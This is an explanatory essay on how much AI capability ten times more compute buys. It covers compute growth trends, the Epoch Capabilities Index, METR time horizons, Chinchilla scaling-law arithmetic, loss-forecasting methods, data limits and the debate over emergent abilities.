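# Forecasting how much AI progress a year of additional compute will bring

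## Compute, training and how progress is measured

Compute is the amount of calculation used to build or run an AI model. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two decimal numbers. Companies that make large language models have multiplied the compute behind their best systems year after year. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps public records on AI models and hardware, calls compute the best predictor we have of broad AI capability.

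A developer has to commit to this compute, renting data centres or buying chips for billions of dollars, before it knows what the resulting model will be able to do. If it trains with ten times more compute within a year, how much better will its models be, and will anyone outside the company notice? Answering this requires a unit for compute, a unit for model capability, and some sense of how unusual a tenfold increase in one year would be.

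### Where the compute goes

A language model is a very large formula with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. A training run is the process of setting them. Software gives the model an example, measures how wrong the output is, and shifts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with more examples for weeks or months on thousands of chips.

Training runs normally start with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of data. As a rule of thumb, this takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, which is a word or part of one. Two of the six are used to make the prediction and four to work out the correction. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. Multiplying six by 175 billion by 300 billion gives 3.15 × 10²³ FLOP, close to the 3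 × 10²³ in Epoch AI's records. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, three years later, took 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, nearly 70 times as much.

Reinforcement learning (RL) follows pretraining. The model attempts tasks, such as a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the developer adjusts it towards the attempts that score well. Much of the compute goes into producing the attempts. AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing program from Google DeepMind, is an extreme case because most of its training compute went into simulated games. Epoch AI excludes it from its preferred trend for frontier models because AlphaGo Zero and the related AlphaGo Master are enough to distort the trend by themselves.

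Inference, which means running a finished model, takes the rest. It needs only the prediction part of the work, about two FLOP per parameter per token, so a reply of 1,000 tokens from GPT-3 takes 3.5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. Some 900 million such replies take as much compute as the original training run. Popular products produce replies quickly, and newer models write long passages of reasoning before they answer, which multiplies the tokens. FLOP are also a poorer measure of inference than of training, since the speed of inference depends heavily on a chip's memory and its links to other chips. On Epoch AI's *AI scaling* page, Jason Li estimates that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year when raw compute capacity grew 2.6 times.

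"Ten times more compute" can mean a pretraining run ten times larger, an RL stage ten times larger, much longer reasoning when the model is used, or a company owning ten times as many chips. These won't necessarily produce the same improvement, so forecasters have to specify which one they mean.

### One scale from many benchmarks

Benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule, provide the raw data for measuring AI progress. Epoch AI finds that they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models all score near the top and the test no longer separates them. A forecast that spans several model generations therefore needs a measure that stays useful for longer.

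The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is an attempt at this. Epoch AI builds it from 41 benchmarks, using a method it set out in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a paper that Google DeepMind funded and partly wrote. Each model *m* gets an ability C, and each benchmark *b* gets a difficulty D and a slope *a*. The formula for the expected score is

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(C − D)))

which traces an S-shaped curve, the logistic curve, from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals the difficulty of the benchmark should score one half. Take an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2. A model at 150 scores 50%, a model at 160 scores 88%, and a model at 170 scores 98%. The same ten points of ability are worth 38 percentage points of score in the middle of the curve and only 10 near the top.

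Statisticians don't know any C, D or *a* in advance, so they estimate them all together by finding the values that best reproduce a table of scores with many gaps. This is possible because the tests taken by different models overlap. If models X and Y have both taken an easy test, and models Y and Z have both taken a hard one, then X and Z can be compared even though they have no test in common. The fit doesn't determine the units, so Epoch AI sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5 at 150. It scores only models with at least four benchmark results. The index starts in 2023 because data on older models are too sparse, even though the benchmark set includes many old tests, as a member of Epoch AI explained in the comments under *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*.

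The newest AI models are the most likely to score on the flat top of the curve, where a single test measures ability less precisely. *A benchmark is a sensor* illustrates this with a simplified model of a hard mathematics test, the top tier of FrontierMath. A score of 50% on that test implies an ECI of 161.6, give or take 0.75, while a score of 95% implies 176, give or take 4.

Published scores therefore have wide margins. In Epoch AI's data from 1 September 2026, Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 (90% interval 159.3 to 165.8) and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7 (159.0 to 164.9). Those intervals came from refitting the index on 500 resampled versions of the data. On 4 November 2026 Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model, which estimates a distribution of plausible values for every ability and difficulty at once. Emilia Álvarez and Alexander Barry, who announced the change on Epoch AI's *Publications* page,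 say it gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and lets models be compared directly.

A forecast in ECI points should include the date of the data, because the models' scores are estimated jointly and new results for one model can shift the scores of others. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's score rose from 161.1 at the start of September 2026 to 162 two weeks later.

### What a point means

A score such as 160 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. For example, 20 points separate Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024), which scores 130, from GPT-5 (August 2025), which scores 150. Epoch AI estimates that the best models have gained 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, up from 6 a year before that. At the recent rate, a ten-point gain takes between eight and nine months. The scale's zero is arbitrary, like that of the Celsius scale, so GPT-5's 15%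 higher score does not mean it is 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A higher score also doesn't mean that a model is better at everything. When Epoch AI's Alexander Barry and Jaeho Lee compared the leading models in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra led the general index with 166 to 164 for Claude Fable 5.1. On software engineering benchmarks alone, Fable led with 167 to Astra's 164. Developers can also tune a model to do well on known benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this inflates some scores, and sees some evidence that makers of models with downloadable weights do it more aggressively.

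A deeper objection is that the distances between models on the scale depend on the choice of a logistic curve, which determines how many points a given rise in benchmark score is worth. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so in theory a step from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as one from 140 to 150. But the curve is a convention from psychometrics, the study of mental testing, and wasn't derived from studying AI models. People in that field have argued for decades over whether the step from an IQ of 85 to 100 is the same size as the step from 130 to 145. A curve with thinner tails, or a lopsided one, might fit the benchmark scores about as well, but it would stretch some gaps between models and shrink others. The formula also assumes that all benchmarks follow the same curve after adjusting for difficulty and slope, which is only roughly true.

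The choice of tests also affects measured progress. Benchmark designers aim at what current models can almost do, and since 2024 they have favoured mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. If such tests show larger gaps between recent models than older tests did, they could account for some of an apparent speed-up.

The ranking of models and the broad upward trend would be the same under almost any reasonable choice of curve, but small gaps between neighbouring models might change. "About 14 more points next year" is a usable prediction, because anyone can check it against results from the same procedure. "More than twice as much progress per year as before reasoning models" is less reliable, because it depends on the spacing that the curve imposes.

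### Time horizons

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, chose a unit that needs less explanation. Its staff assembled tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity and timed skilled people on them. Some take seconds and others many hours. METR then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve of the same S-shape as before:

probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(log *h* − log *t*)))

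Here *t* is the time a person needs for the task and *h* is the model's time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the model has a 50% chance of completing the task. METR also reports an 80% horizon, which is shorter. The method is similar to the ECI's, except that task difficulty is measured by how long people take instead of being estimated in the fit.

A four-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the model works, which may be only minutes. It also doesn't mean that the model could take over four hours of someone's ordinary work, because METR's tasks have clearer goals and require less context than most jobs. The horizon also depends on whose work is timed. On tasks from METR's own code, the organisation's engineers were around ten times faster than the outsiders it hired as a baseline. If faster people had set the reference times, every horizon would be shorter. Shortening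 them all by a constant factor would not change the doubling time, which is a good reason to forecast doublings rather than hours.

Measuring progress in hours is also misleading in another way. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6, released ten weeks later. That upgrade amounts to 1.3 doublings, but measured in minutes it was a bigger advance than the entire history of AI up to Opus 4.5, which is implausible. The two models were 5.0 points apart on the ECI in Epoch AI's September data. This roughly fits the rule of thumb Epoch AI gave when it launched the index, that five points correspond to one doubling of the horizon. One pair of models is weak evidence, especially since METR has few tasks this long and its error margins widen steeply for the longest horizons.

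Charts of the ECI and of time horizons look much alike when the horizons are plotted on a logarithmic scale. On a linear scale, the ECI rises in a fairly straight line while time horizons curve sharply upwards, so people often cite the first as evidence of steady progress and the second as evidence of an explosion. Neither measurement can settle whether the line or the curve better reflects "true" capability.

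### How fast compute grows

People often mix up growth rates for "AI compute" because they use the phrase for four quantities that grow at different speeds: the chips the whole industry adds, the money one company spends, the size of one building and the size of one training run.

The industry's supply of chips grows most slowly. Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023, after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4, it grew by a factor of about 6. There are signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, ships in volume.

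Spending by the leading developers has grown faster than this. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Spending is only a loose guide to the amount of computation, though, because new chips deliver more FLOP per dollar and scarcity can push up rental prices. The total also covers both research and serving customers, which Epoch AI separates in its breakdown of company accounts.

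A single company can keep increasing its compute faster than the supply of chips grows by taking a larger share of that supply. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so they had room to outbid others. That room is limited, because a company whose compute grows fourfold a year while the world's grows 2.5-fold increases its share 1.6-fold annually and quadruples it in three years. Faster chip production would loosen the limit, but with capital spending on AI already approaching $1 trillion a year, Epoch AI judges that a real acceleration would require dramatic economic changes.

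The record for the largest single AI data centre has grown at a pace in between, doubling every seven months since August 2024, or growing 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI measures sites in H100 equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match a site's peak speed. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000, and Meta's Prometheus held it in late May 2026 with about 760,000. The trend rests on ten observations, most of them derived from power supply and satellite images. When Epoch AI added realistic errors to its data, the growth rate ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), an earlier count, found that the performance of leading systems doubled every nine months, or grew about 2.5 times a year, which falls within that range.

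Data centre growth is also uneven. In June 2026 the group expected no data centre to exceed SpaceXAI's Colossus 2, at about 1.1 million H100 equivalents, by any meaningful margin until the second half of 2027, when several much larger ones are due. A forecast that applies "3.3 times a year" to a particular twelve months could be badly wrong in either direction.

A company can have several times as much compute as the largest single site. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's disclosed power capacity is equivalent to roughly 1.7 million H100s, while the largest single site held about 470,000 H100 equivalents at the end of 2025. Totals for other developers are less certain. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025, because outsiders cannot see how Google divides its chips between the laboratory, cloud customers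 and other products.

The compute used in a single training run is the quantity closest to the question. Epoch AI concluded from data up to May 2024 that training compute for notable and frontier models grows 4 to 5 times a year. It checked the trend by extrapolating from GPT-3 at 4 times a year. This gives 1 × 10²⁵ FLOP for the largest model when GPT-4 appeared and 4 × 10²⁵ when Google's Gemini Ultra did; the estimates for the two models are 2 × 10²⁵ and 5 × 10²⁵. The rate is much less certain over shorter periods, with a 90% interval of 1.5 to 11.8 times a year for February 2022 to May 2024. The data stop before the first reasoning models, so the trend describes runs that consisted mostly of pretraining.

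By a rough calculation, the old trend in training compute could have continued, but only just. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at peak. If a developer had used the whole of the largest site of May 2026 for one 90-day run, with the chips averaging a third of peak speed, the run would have reached about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 200 times GPT-4's training compute. Extending the old trend from GPT-4 to the same summer gives between 2 and 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Staying on the trend would therefore have taken roughly an entire record-sized site for three months, and developers do not normally use sites this way. As Epoch AI points out, one data centre need not serve as one training cluster, and linking several campuses into a cluster is possible but still uncommon. From here on, training runs can grow faster than the largest site only if they last longer, use the chips more efficiently or spread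 over several sites.

### Years to a tenfold increase

A quantity that multiplies by *g* every year takes 1/log₁₀(*g*) years to grow tenfold. If *g* is 2.5, log₁₀(*g*) is about 0.398, so tenfold growth takes about 2.5 years.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Years to tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| New AI chip capacity, worldwide | 2.5× | 2.5 |
| OpenAI's compute spending | 3× | 2.1 |
| Largest single data centre | 3.3× | 1.9 |
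| Anthropic's compute spending | 4× | 1.7 |
| One frontier training run (data to May 2024) | 4–5× | 1.7–1.4 |

None of the trends in the table reaches tenfold growth in a single year. If a developer trains with ten times more compute than it did a year earlier, but its total compute has grown at an ordinary rate, it must have moved compute to training from other uses.

Suppose a developer's largest training run used 10% of its compute last year. A run ten times larger this year would need a third of the developer's total compute if that total has tripled, or a quarter if it has quadrupled. Either is feasible if the company is willing to take chips away from smaller experiments or from customers, though this has drawbacks. But the share can't keep growing for long. If total compute triples two years in a row, a second tenfold increase would need 111% of it.

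## How far ten times more compute lowers prediction error

Extra training compute has its most predictable effect on loss, a model's average error in predicting text it has not seen. At each point in a passage, the model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed, and the loss is the average of these errors. A model with a loss of 1.85 gives the right token a geometric average probability of about 16%, since e^(−1.85) is 0.157. No model can reach a loss of zero, because the preceding text does not always determine the next token.

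### From Kaplan to Chinchilla

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI found that the loss of language models falls along a power law as compute grows. This means that every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the loss by the same factor, so the results form a straight line on logarithmic axes. Others have since found much the same slope. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) surveys the literature and reports that nearly all studies that fit a simple power law get an exponent of about 0.05, which means that ten times more compute cuts loss by about 11%.

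A developer can use compute to train a larger model or to train on more text. Kaplan and colleagues recommended that, with ten times more compute, developers make the model 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times as much text. Several developers followed this approach and trained models with hundreds of billions of parameters on only about 300 billion tokens.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) concluded instead, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, that model size and the amount of training text should grow in equal proportion. They based this on over 400 models trained at DeepMind, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters. To test it, they trained Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This used the same amount of compute as DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla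 predicted text better than Gopher in every part of a large public collection.

The disagreement came partly from the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. Developers normally lower it towards the end of a run. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule for every model and measured losses partway through, before the learning rate had fallen, so training on less text looked less effective than it was.

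### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues summarised their runs in one equation:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss at the end of pretraining, N the number of parameters and D the number of training tokens. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited text. A/N^α is the penalty for a model of limited size, and B/D^β is the penalty for a limited amount of training text. Together they make up the reducible loss. A and B scale the penalties, while α and β set how fast they shrink as N and D grow. The published values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28.

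Training takes about 6ND FLOP, so on a fixed budget C a larger model has to make do with fewer tokens. To find the best compromise, substitute C/6N for D and set the derivative of L with respect to N to zero. The loss is lowest where

α × A/N^α = β × B/D^β

At the best split of a fixed compute budget C between parameters N and training tokens D, making the model slightly larger would save exactly as much loss as the missing text would add. The best N therefore grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best D as C^(α/(α+β)). *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives the full derivation and notes that α and β are nearly equal in practice, so the best ratio of tokens to parameters hardly changes with compute. With this split, the loss from limited model size and the loss from limited data both shrink as C^(−αβ/(α+β)). With the published values that exponent is −0.154,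 and 10^(−0.154) is 0.70, so ten times more compute removes 30% of the reducible loss, whatever the starting budget.

### From 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP

For a training budget of 10²⁵ FLOP, about half of GPT-4's, the published constants give the lowest predicted loss at 117 billion parameters and 14 trillion tokens. The size penalty is then 0.070 and the text penalty 0.085, so the loss is 1.69 + 0.155 = 1.845.

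With 10²⁶ FLOP, the recommendation rises to 330 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens. The penalties fall to 0.049 and 0.060, and the loss falls to 1.799. The reducible loss has dropped by 30%, but the total has dropped by only 2.5% because E makes up most of the loss at this scale. The model now gives the right token a probability of 16.5%, up from 15.8%, and a perfect model would give it 18.5%.

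This is far less than the 11% that a simple power law predicts, but the two agree at smaller scales. Between 10²⁰ and 10²¹ FLOP, a range that many research groups can afford, the formula of Hoffmann and colleagues also gives a fall in total loss of about 10%. The power law fits well there because the reducible part of the loss is still large. Extending it to 10²⁶ FLOP ignores the floor and gives a fall about four times too large.

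*Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* (2026) shows the same mistake on real models. The study used five small models from the public Pythia family to predict the loss of larger ones on a test of guessing the last word of a passage. A power law without a floor was off by 22% on average. Adding a floor cut the error to 6% for one version of the models and 10% for another.

### Other estimates of the constants

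Oddly, the worked example implies training on over 120 tokens per parameter at 10²⁵ FLOP, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla on 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio their other two analyses supported.

In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) traced the discrepancy to faults in the original fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered the losses of 240 runs from the position and colour of dots in a published chart, then refitted the same equation. The published exponent β, 0.28, had been rounded from 0.2849, which inflates the text penalty by about 13% at a typical dataset size. More seriously, the original team had averaged the errors instead of adding them, so the fitting software stopped before it found the best values. This also produced error margins so narrow that they would have required some 600,000 training runs. The corrected fit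 gives an optimum of about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with Chinchilla.

Muennighoff and colleagues, in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023), fitted the equation to a different body of web text called C4. The three sets of constants give these results for the same tenfold increase:

| Constants | Loss at 10²⁵ | Loss at 10²⁶ | Fall in total | Fall in reducible part | Best number of tokens at 10²⁶ |
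|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.845 | 1.799 | 2.5% | 30% | 50 trillion |
| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.912 | 1.880 | 1.7% | 34% | 16 trillion |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* | 1.963 | 1.932 | 1.6% | 33% | 18 trillion |

Reducible loss falls by a similar proportion in every row, so an estimate of about a third is fairly safe. The absolute numbers are much less certain. Besiroglu and colleagues report a standard error of 0.03 on E, which is as large as the improvement they would predict from ten times more compute. Also, 10²⁶ FLOP is over 30,000 times the largest budget in the fixed-compute experiments of Hoffmann and colleagues, who had already noticed that their results curved slightly away from a straight line.

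Developers also depart from the optimal split on purpose, because a smaller model trained on more text is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. By the constants of Besiroglu and colleagues, a model a quarter of the optimal size, trained on four times the text, loses about a quarter of the gain from tenfold compute. This affects a forecast only if the developer changes how it splits compute from one model to the next. If last year's model was equally undersized, the new one still improves by the full amount.

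### Predicting a large run from small ones

A developer planning an expensive run can fit its own constants instead of relying on those from 2022. It first fixes the mix of text, the design of the model, and rules for adjusting settings such as the learning rate as the model grows. Then it trains many small models at several compute budgets, trying a range of model sizes at each. Hoffmann and colleagues used nine budgets between 6 × 10¹⁸ and 3 × 10²¹ FLOP. At each budget, loss fell and then rose as model size increased, and the best size was the one with the lowest loss.

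The developer fits a formula to the final losses of the smaller runs, checks it against a few somewhat larger runs left out of the fit, and extrapolates it to the full compute budget. Strict rules matter because the large run is too expensive to tune by trial and error.

The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models. The company fitted L = aC^b + c, where L is loss, C is compute and c is the irreducible loss, to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. That limit is about 2 × 10²¹ FLOP, based on Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the large run began, without using any of its partial results, and tested it on internal company code that was not in the training data. The final loss was very close to the prediction. This is impressive over such a long range, but it is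 a single case, and a company has little reason to publish forecasts that missed.

Open research offers more cases over shorter ranges. *Beyond the Log-Linear Frontier* fitted a curve to 221 runs of models with up to 4 billion parameters and predicted 24 larger runs with an average error of 1.3%, or 0.8% with a more flexible curve. In particle physics, *Predict before you train* (2026) fitted a law to small models of particle collisions and predicted, to within 1%, five later runs that used up to 113 times more compute. *InfoLaw* (2026) accounts for changes in the text mix and repeated text as well as size. Its average error was 0.15% on models with up to 7 billion parameters, and its largest was 0.96%.

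At the frontier, a 1% error in the loss forecast is large compared with the gain from ten times more compute. In the worked example, a run that finished 1% above the predicted loss of 1.799 would be no better than a well-executed run with 2.7 times less compute. To tell whether a tenfold increase produced the expected gain, a developer needs a forecast with an error several times smaller than 1%.

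### Fitting errors over a long range

*Scaling Laws, Carefully* (Lilian Weng, 2026) reviews how far such forecasts can be trusted. Weng calls scaling laws one of the most critical empirical findings in deep learning, but devotes a section to how tricky they are to fit. The review ends with a simulation in which readers can change the rounding of the losses, the amount of noise and the range of the small runs, and see how slight differences lead to very different forecasts for large models. DeepTech深科技's *翁荔最新博文深度拆解Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the simulation in detail.

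Even the definition of model size can change a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues left out the parameters that convert tokens into numbers, which are a considerable share of a small model but very little of a large one. Weng cites 2024 work by Pearce and Song showing that this choice explains much of the gap between the two scaling laws. *(Mis)Fitting*, a wider survey by Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), similarly concludes that the equation, the training setup and the fitting method can each change a study's findings.

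The standard equation may be part of the problem. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicted larger runs poorly, and did worse as the gap in compute widened. *Skaling* (2026) compared it with an alternative formula. When the small runs covered a full grid of model sizes and text lengths, the standard equation's error far outside the grid was about three times its error inside, and the alternative did hardly any better. When the runs covered only an L-shaped part of the grid, the standard equation's error far outside the grid quadrupled, while the alternative's stayed low. So a developer can get a good forecast from an imperfect equation if its small runs cover a wide enough mix of model sizes and text lengths.

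*Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) is more optimistic than most of this literature. It reports scaling laws that, with rigorous tuning, hold even for models of a few million parameters, though it too advises care in extrapolating them. Some of the failures that others report may therefore come from badly tuned small models, which make the curve look steeper or flatter than it is.

### Running short of text

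The formula assumes that every training token is new. That was still realistic at 10²⁶ FLOP. The 2025 forum essay *Slowdown After 2028* reports that Qwen 3 was trained on 36 trillion tokens and Llama 4 Scout on 40 trillion. But the optimal amount of text grows roughly with the square root of compute, so each tenfold increase in compute requires about three times as much text.

Current model designs need even more text. A mixture-of-experts model saves compute by using only a fraction of its parameters on each token. According to measurements the essay cites, a model with one parameter in 32 active needs about six times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. From this, the essay estimates that a run of 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about what the largest site of May 2026 could deliver in three months, would ideally use 400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, held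 about 240 trillion tokens before 2023, and developers would filter out most of them.

Developers who lack enough new text can reuse what they have. In experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues, up to about five passes over the same text worked nearly as well as the same amount of new text, and up to 15 passes still helped somewhat. Reaching 400 trillion tokens from 40 trillion would take ten passes, which is tolerable, but another tenfold increase in compute would require more than 30. Repetition also seems to harm larger models more, according to 2026 work by Lovelace and colleagues covered in Weng's review, although stronger safeguards against memorising the text reduce the damage.

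These estimates multiply several uncertain ratios and leave out video and machine-written text, but they suggest that a developer near the frontier should not count on removing 30% of reducible loss with its next tenfold increase in pretraining compute. A commenter argues in *Since the end of (very weak) training scaling laws* that a shortage of text would stop developers from using the law to make better models, but would not prove the law false.

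### Changing the recipe

Training on a different mix of text changes the fitted constants, including the floor, E. E is 1.69 in the published fit of Hoffmann and colleagues and 1.87 in the fit to C4, so a model with a loss of 1.9 on one body of text isn't necessarily better than one with a loss of 2.0 on another. The best model size also changes. With Gopher's training compute, it is 73 billion parameters by one method on C4 and 40 billion by another method on DeepMind's own web text.

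Changing a model's design has similar effects. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) studied models that fill in a whole passage step by step instead of writing from left to right. These models' exponents were close to the usual ones, but the best split of compute between model size and text used 2.2 to 6.7 times more text than Chinchilla's. *How to Upscale Neural Networks with Scaling Law?* (2025), a survey of over 50 studies, finds that mixture-of-experts models and models that handle images often deviate from the standard pattern. Developers can repeat the small runs for each new design, but outsiders can't adjust for the change because they usually don't know what it was.

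### Failed and unstable runs

A scaling law describes training runs that went well. Runs on thousands of chips crash regularly, and Foreman's lecture *Pre-Training LLMs on a Supercomputer* (Argonne National Laboratory, 2026) spends twice as long on keeping a run going as on starting it. But crashes mostly waste time and money. In the worked example, losing a fifth of 10²⁶ FLOP to them would raise the final loss by only 0.004.

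Errors that don't stop the run can do more harm. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, in *notes on pretraining parallelisms*, describes two kinds. In some mixture-of-experts designs, each group of parameters picks the tokens it will process from the whole passage. How a token is processed can then depend on later tokens, so the model learns to use information it won't have when it generates text. The other kind comes from rounding. In a common 16-bit number format, adding 1 to a running total ten thousand times gives 2,048, because the format cannot represent 2,049 and rounds it back down. Random rounding errors tend to cancel out, but errors that all go in one direction accumulate. Patel passes on rumours that faults like these hurt Llama 4, Gemini 2 Pro and the early stages of GPT-4's training. His source expected new faults to appear at every new scale. If that is right, a law fitted to small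 runs could miss them.

A loss forecast is useful even when it turns out wrong. If the large run's loss drifts above the predicted curve, engineers know early that something is broken and can look for the fault before they spend the whole budget.

### What the forecast covers

Developers can predict loss at a hundred times the compute to within about 1% if the training recipe stays fixed, there is enough fresh text and the run goes smoothly. The recipe rarely stays fixed from one year to the next, because developers adopt changes that lower the loss in small runs and rely on the advantage holding at full scale. They therefore expect a lower loss than the fixed-recipe forecast, but each change could also introduce a fault that appears only in the large run.

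Companies spend billions of dollars to lower loss, but customers never see it. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that performance on actual tasks has been much harder to predict than loss, partly because small models can do equally badly on a task that larger ones learn.

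## How well prediction error forecasts what a model can do

When ten times more compute lowers a large model's loss by two or three per cent, its score on a particular test may hardly change, or it may rise from near zero to a useful level.

### How a smooth fall in loss becomes a jump in skill

Suppose a task needs an answer of 20 tokens, and a single wrong token spoils it. Write ℓ for the model's average loss on those 20 tokens. The model then gets the whole answer right with probability

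success = e^(−20ℓ)

If each tenfold increase in compute halves ℓ, the success rate changes like this:

| Compute | Loss on the answer (ℓ) | Success |
|---|---|---|
| 1× | 0.4 | 0.03% |
| 10× | 0.2 | 2% |
| 100× | 0.1 | 14% |
| 1,000× | 0.05 | 37% |
| 10,000× | 0.025 | 61% |
| 100,000× | 0.0125 | 78% |

The loss falls by the same factor from each row to the next. The success rate stays near zero at first, climbs by more than 20 percentage points per row, and then starts to level off. Anyone who had tested only the first two models would probably have concluded that such models can't do the task.

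Longer answers need more compute before the success rate starts to rise. If the answer has 200 tokens, the last model in the table succeeds only 8% of the time, and matching the success rates above takes about 2,000 times more compute. Real models do better than this because they can correct their mistakes and their errors tend to cluster in the hard parts of an answer.

The loss that developers track is also an average over all kinds of text, and any given skill is irrelevant to most tokens. If one token in a thousand depends on a step of algebra, and the model's loss on those tokens falls from 3 to 0.1, the model has more or less learned algebra, but this lowers its average loss by only about 0.003.

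### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if larger models have it and smaller models lack it, so that extrapolating from the smaller models' results would not have predicted it. One of its examples is three-digit addition. GPT-3 models failed at this until they reached 13 billion parameters and about 2 × 10²² FLOP of training compute.

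Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of the jumps came from the scoring rules. Over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, appeared under just two rules. One gives an answer no credit if any character is wrong, and the other gives credit on a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the right option the highest probability. When they instead scored arithmetic answers by how far they were from the right ones, the GPT-3 models improved gradually. Even the small models, which had scored zero on a short test, got some sums exactly right when tested on many more questions. The researchers also made image-processing networks appear to gain abilities suddenly by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

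This explains the shape of the curves well, but it only partly helps a forecaster, because many real tasks are also all-or-nothing. A program with one wrong character may not run, and a proof with one false step is invalid. A smoother score can show that a skill is developing, but the forecaster still has to work out when it will be good enough to use.

Some jumps also remain under a different scoring rule. Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, trained models of several sizes on the same text and tested them throughout training. On some tests, including one of school mathematics, the models did no better than guessing until their loss fell below about 2.2, and then they improved steadily. A smoother scoring rule gave the same threshold. A small model trained for a long time and a large one trained briefly did equally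 well if they had reached the same loss. These results are the best experimental support for using loss to predict ability. They hold for a fixed body of text, a fixed tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) and a fixed model design, but developers change all three between generations.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

In 2024, Schaeffer and colleagues identified a further difficulty using five families of models and twelve multiple-choice tests. A multiple-choice score is calculated from the model's loss in several steps. The software converts the log probability the model gives the right answer into a probability, divides that by the total probability of all the listed options, and marks the question right if the correct option has the largest share. The log probability correlated strongly with training compute, but the correlation weakened with every step.

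A model's loss on the right answer can fall without the model getting the question right. For example, a model might assign 2% probability to the right answer on a multiple-choice question and 3% to the most likely wrong one, with nearly all the rest going to words that aren't among the options. It gets the question wrong. A larger model assigns 4% to the right answer, which lowers the loss on that answer from 3.9 to 3.2. With that same loss, the larger model gets the question right if the wrong option's probability has fallen to 1%, but still gets it wrong if that probability has risen to 5%.

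A scaling law for loss on the right answer is not enough to predict a model's score on a multiple-choice test. The forecaster also has to predict how the probabilities of the listed wrong answers will change. Test writers choose plausible wrong answers, so a model that is learning the subject may assign them more probability too, at least for a while.

### Back-tests on benchmarks

OpenAI tried to predict one of GPT-4's skills as well as its loss. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* describes a forecast of its pass rate on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, based on models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI assumed that the negative logarithm of the pass rate falls as a power law in compute, as in the 20-token example above. The forecast was close on a subset of the problems, but OpenAI had set aside the 15 hardest, which small models solve too rarely to give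 a usable trend. The report also describes a test of whether a model judges a bet by its odds or by how it turned out. Earlier models had done worse on this test as they grew, but GPT-4 reversed the trend, so a forecast from the smaller models would have been wrong.

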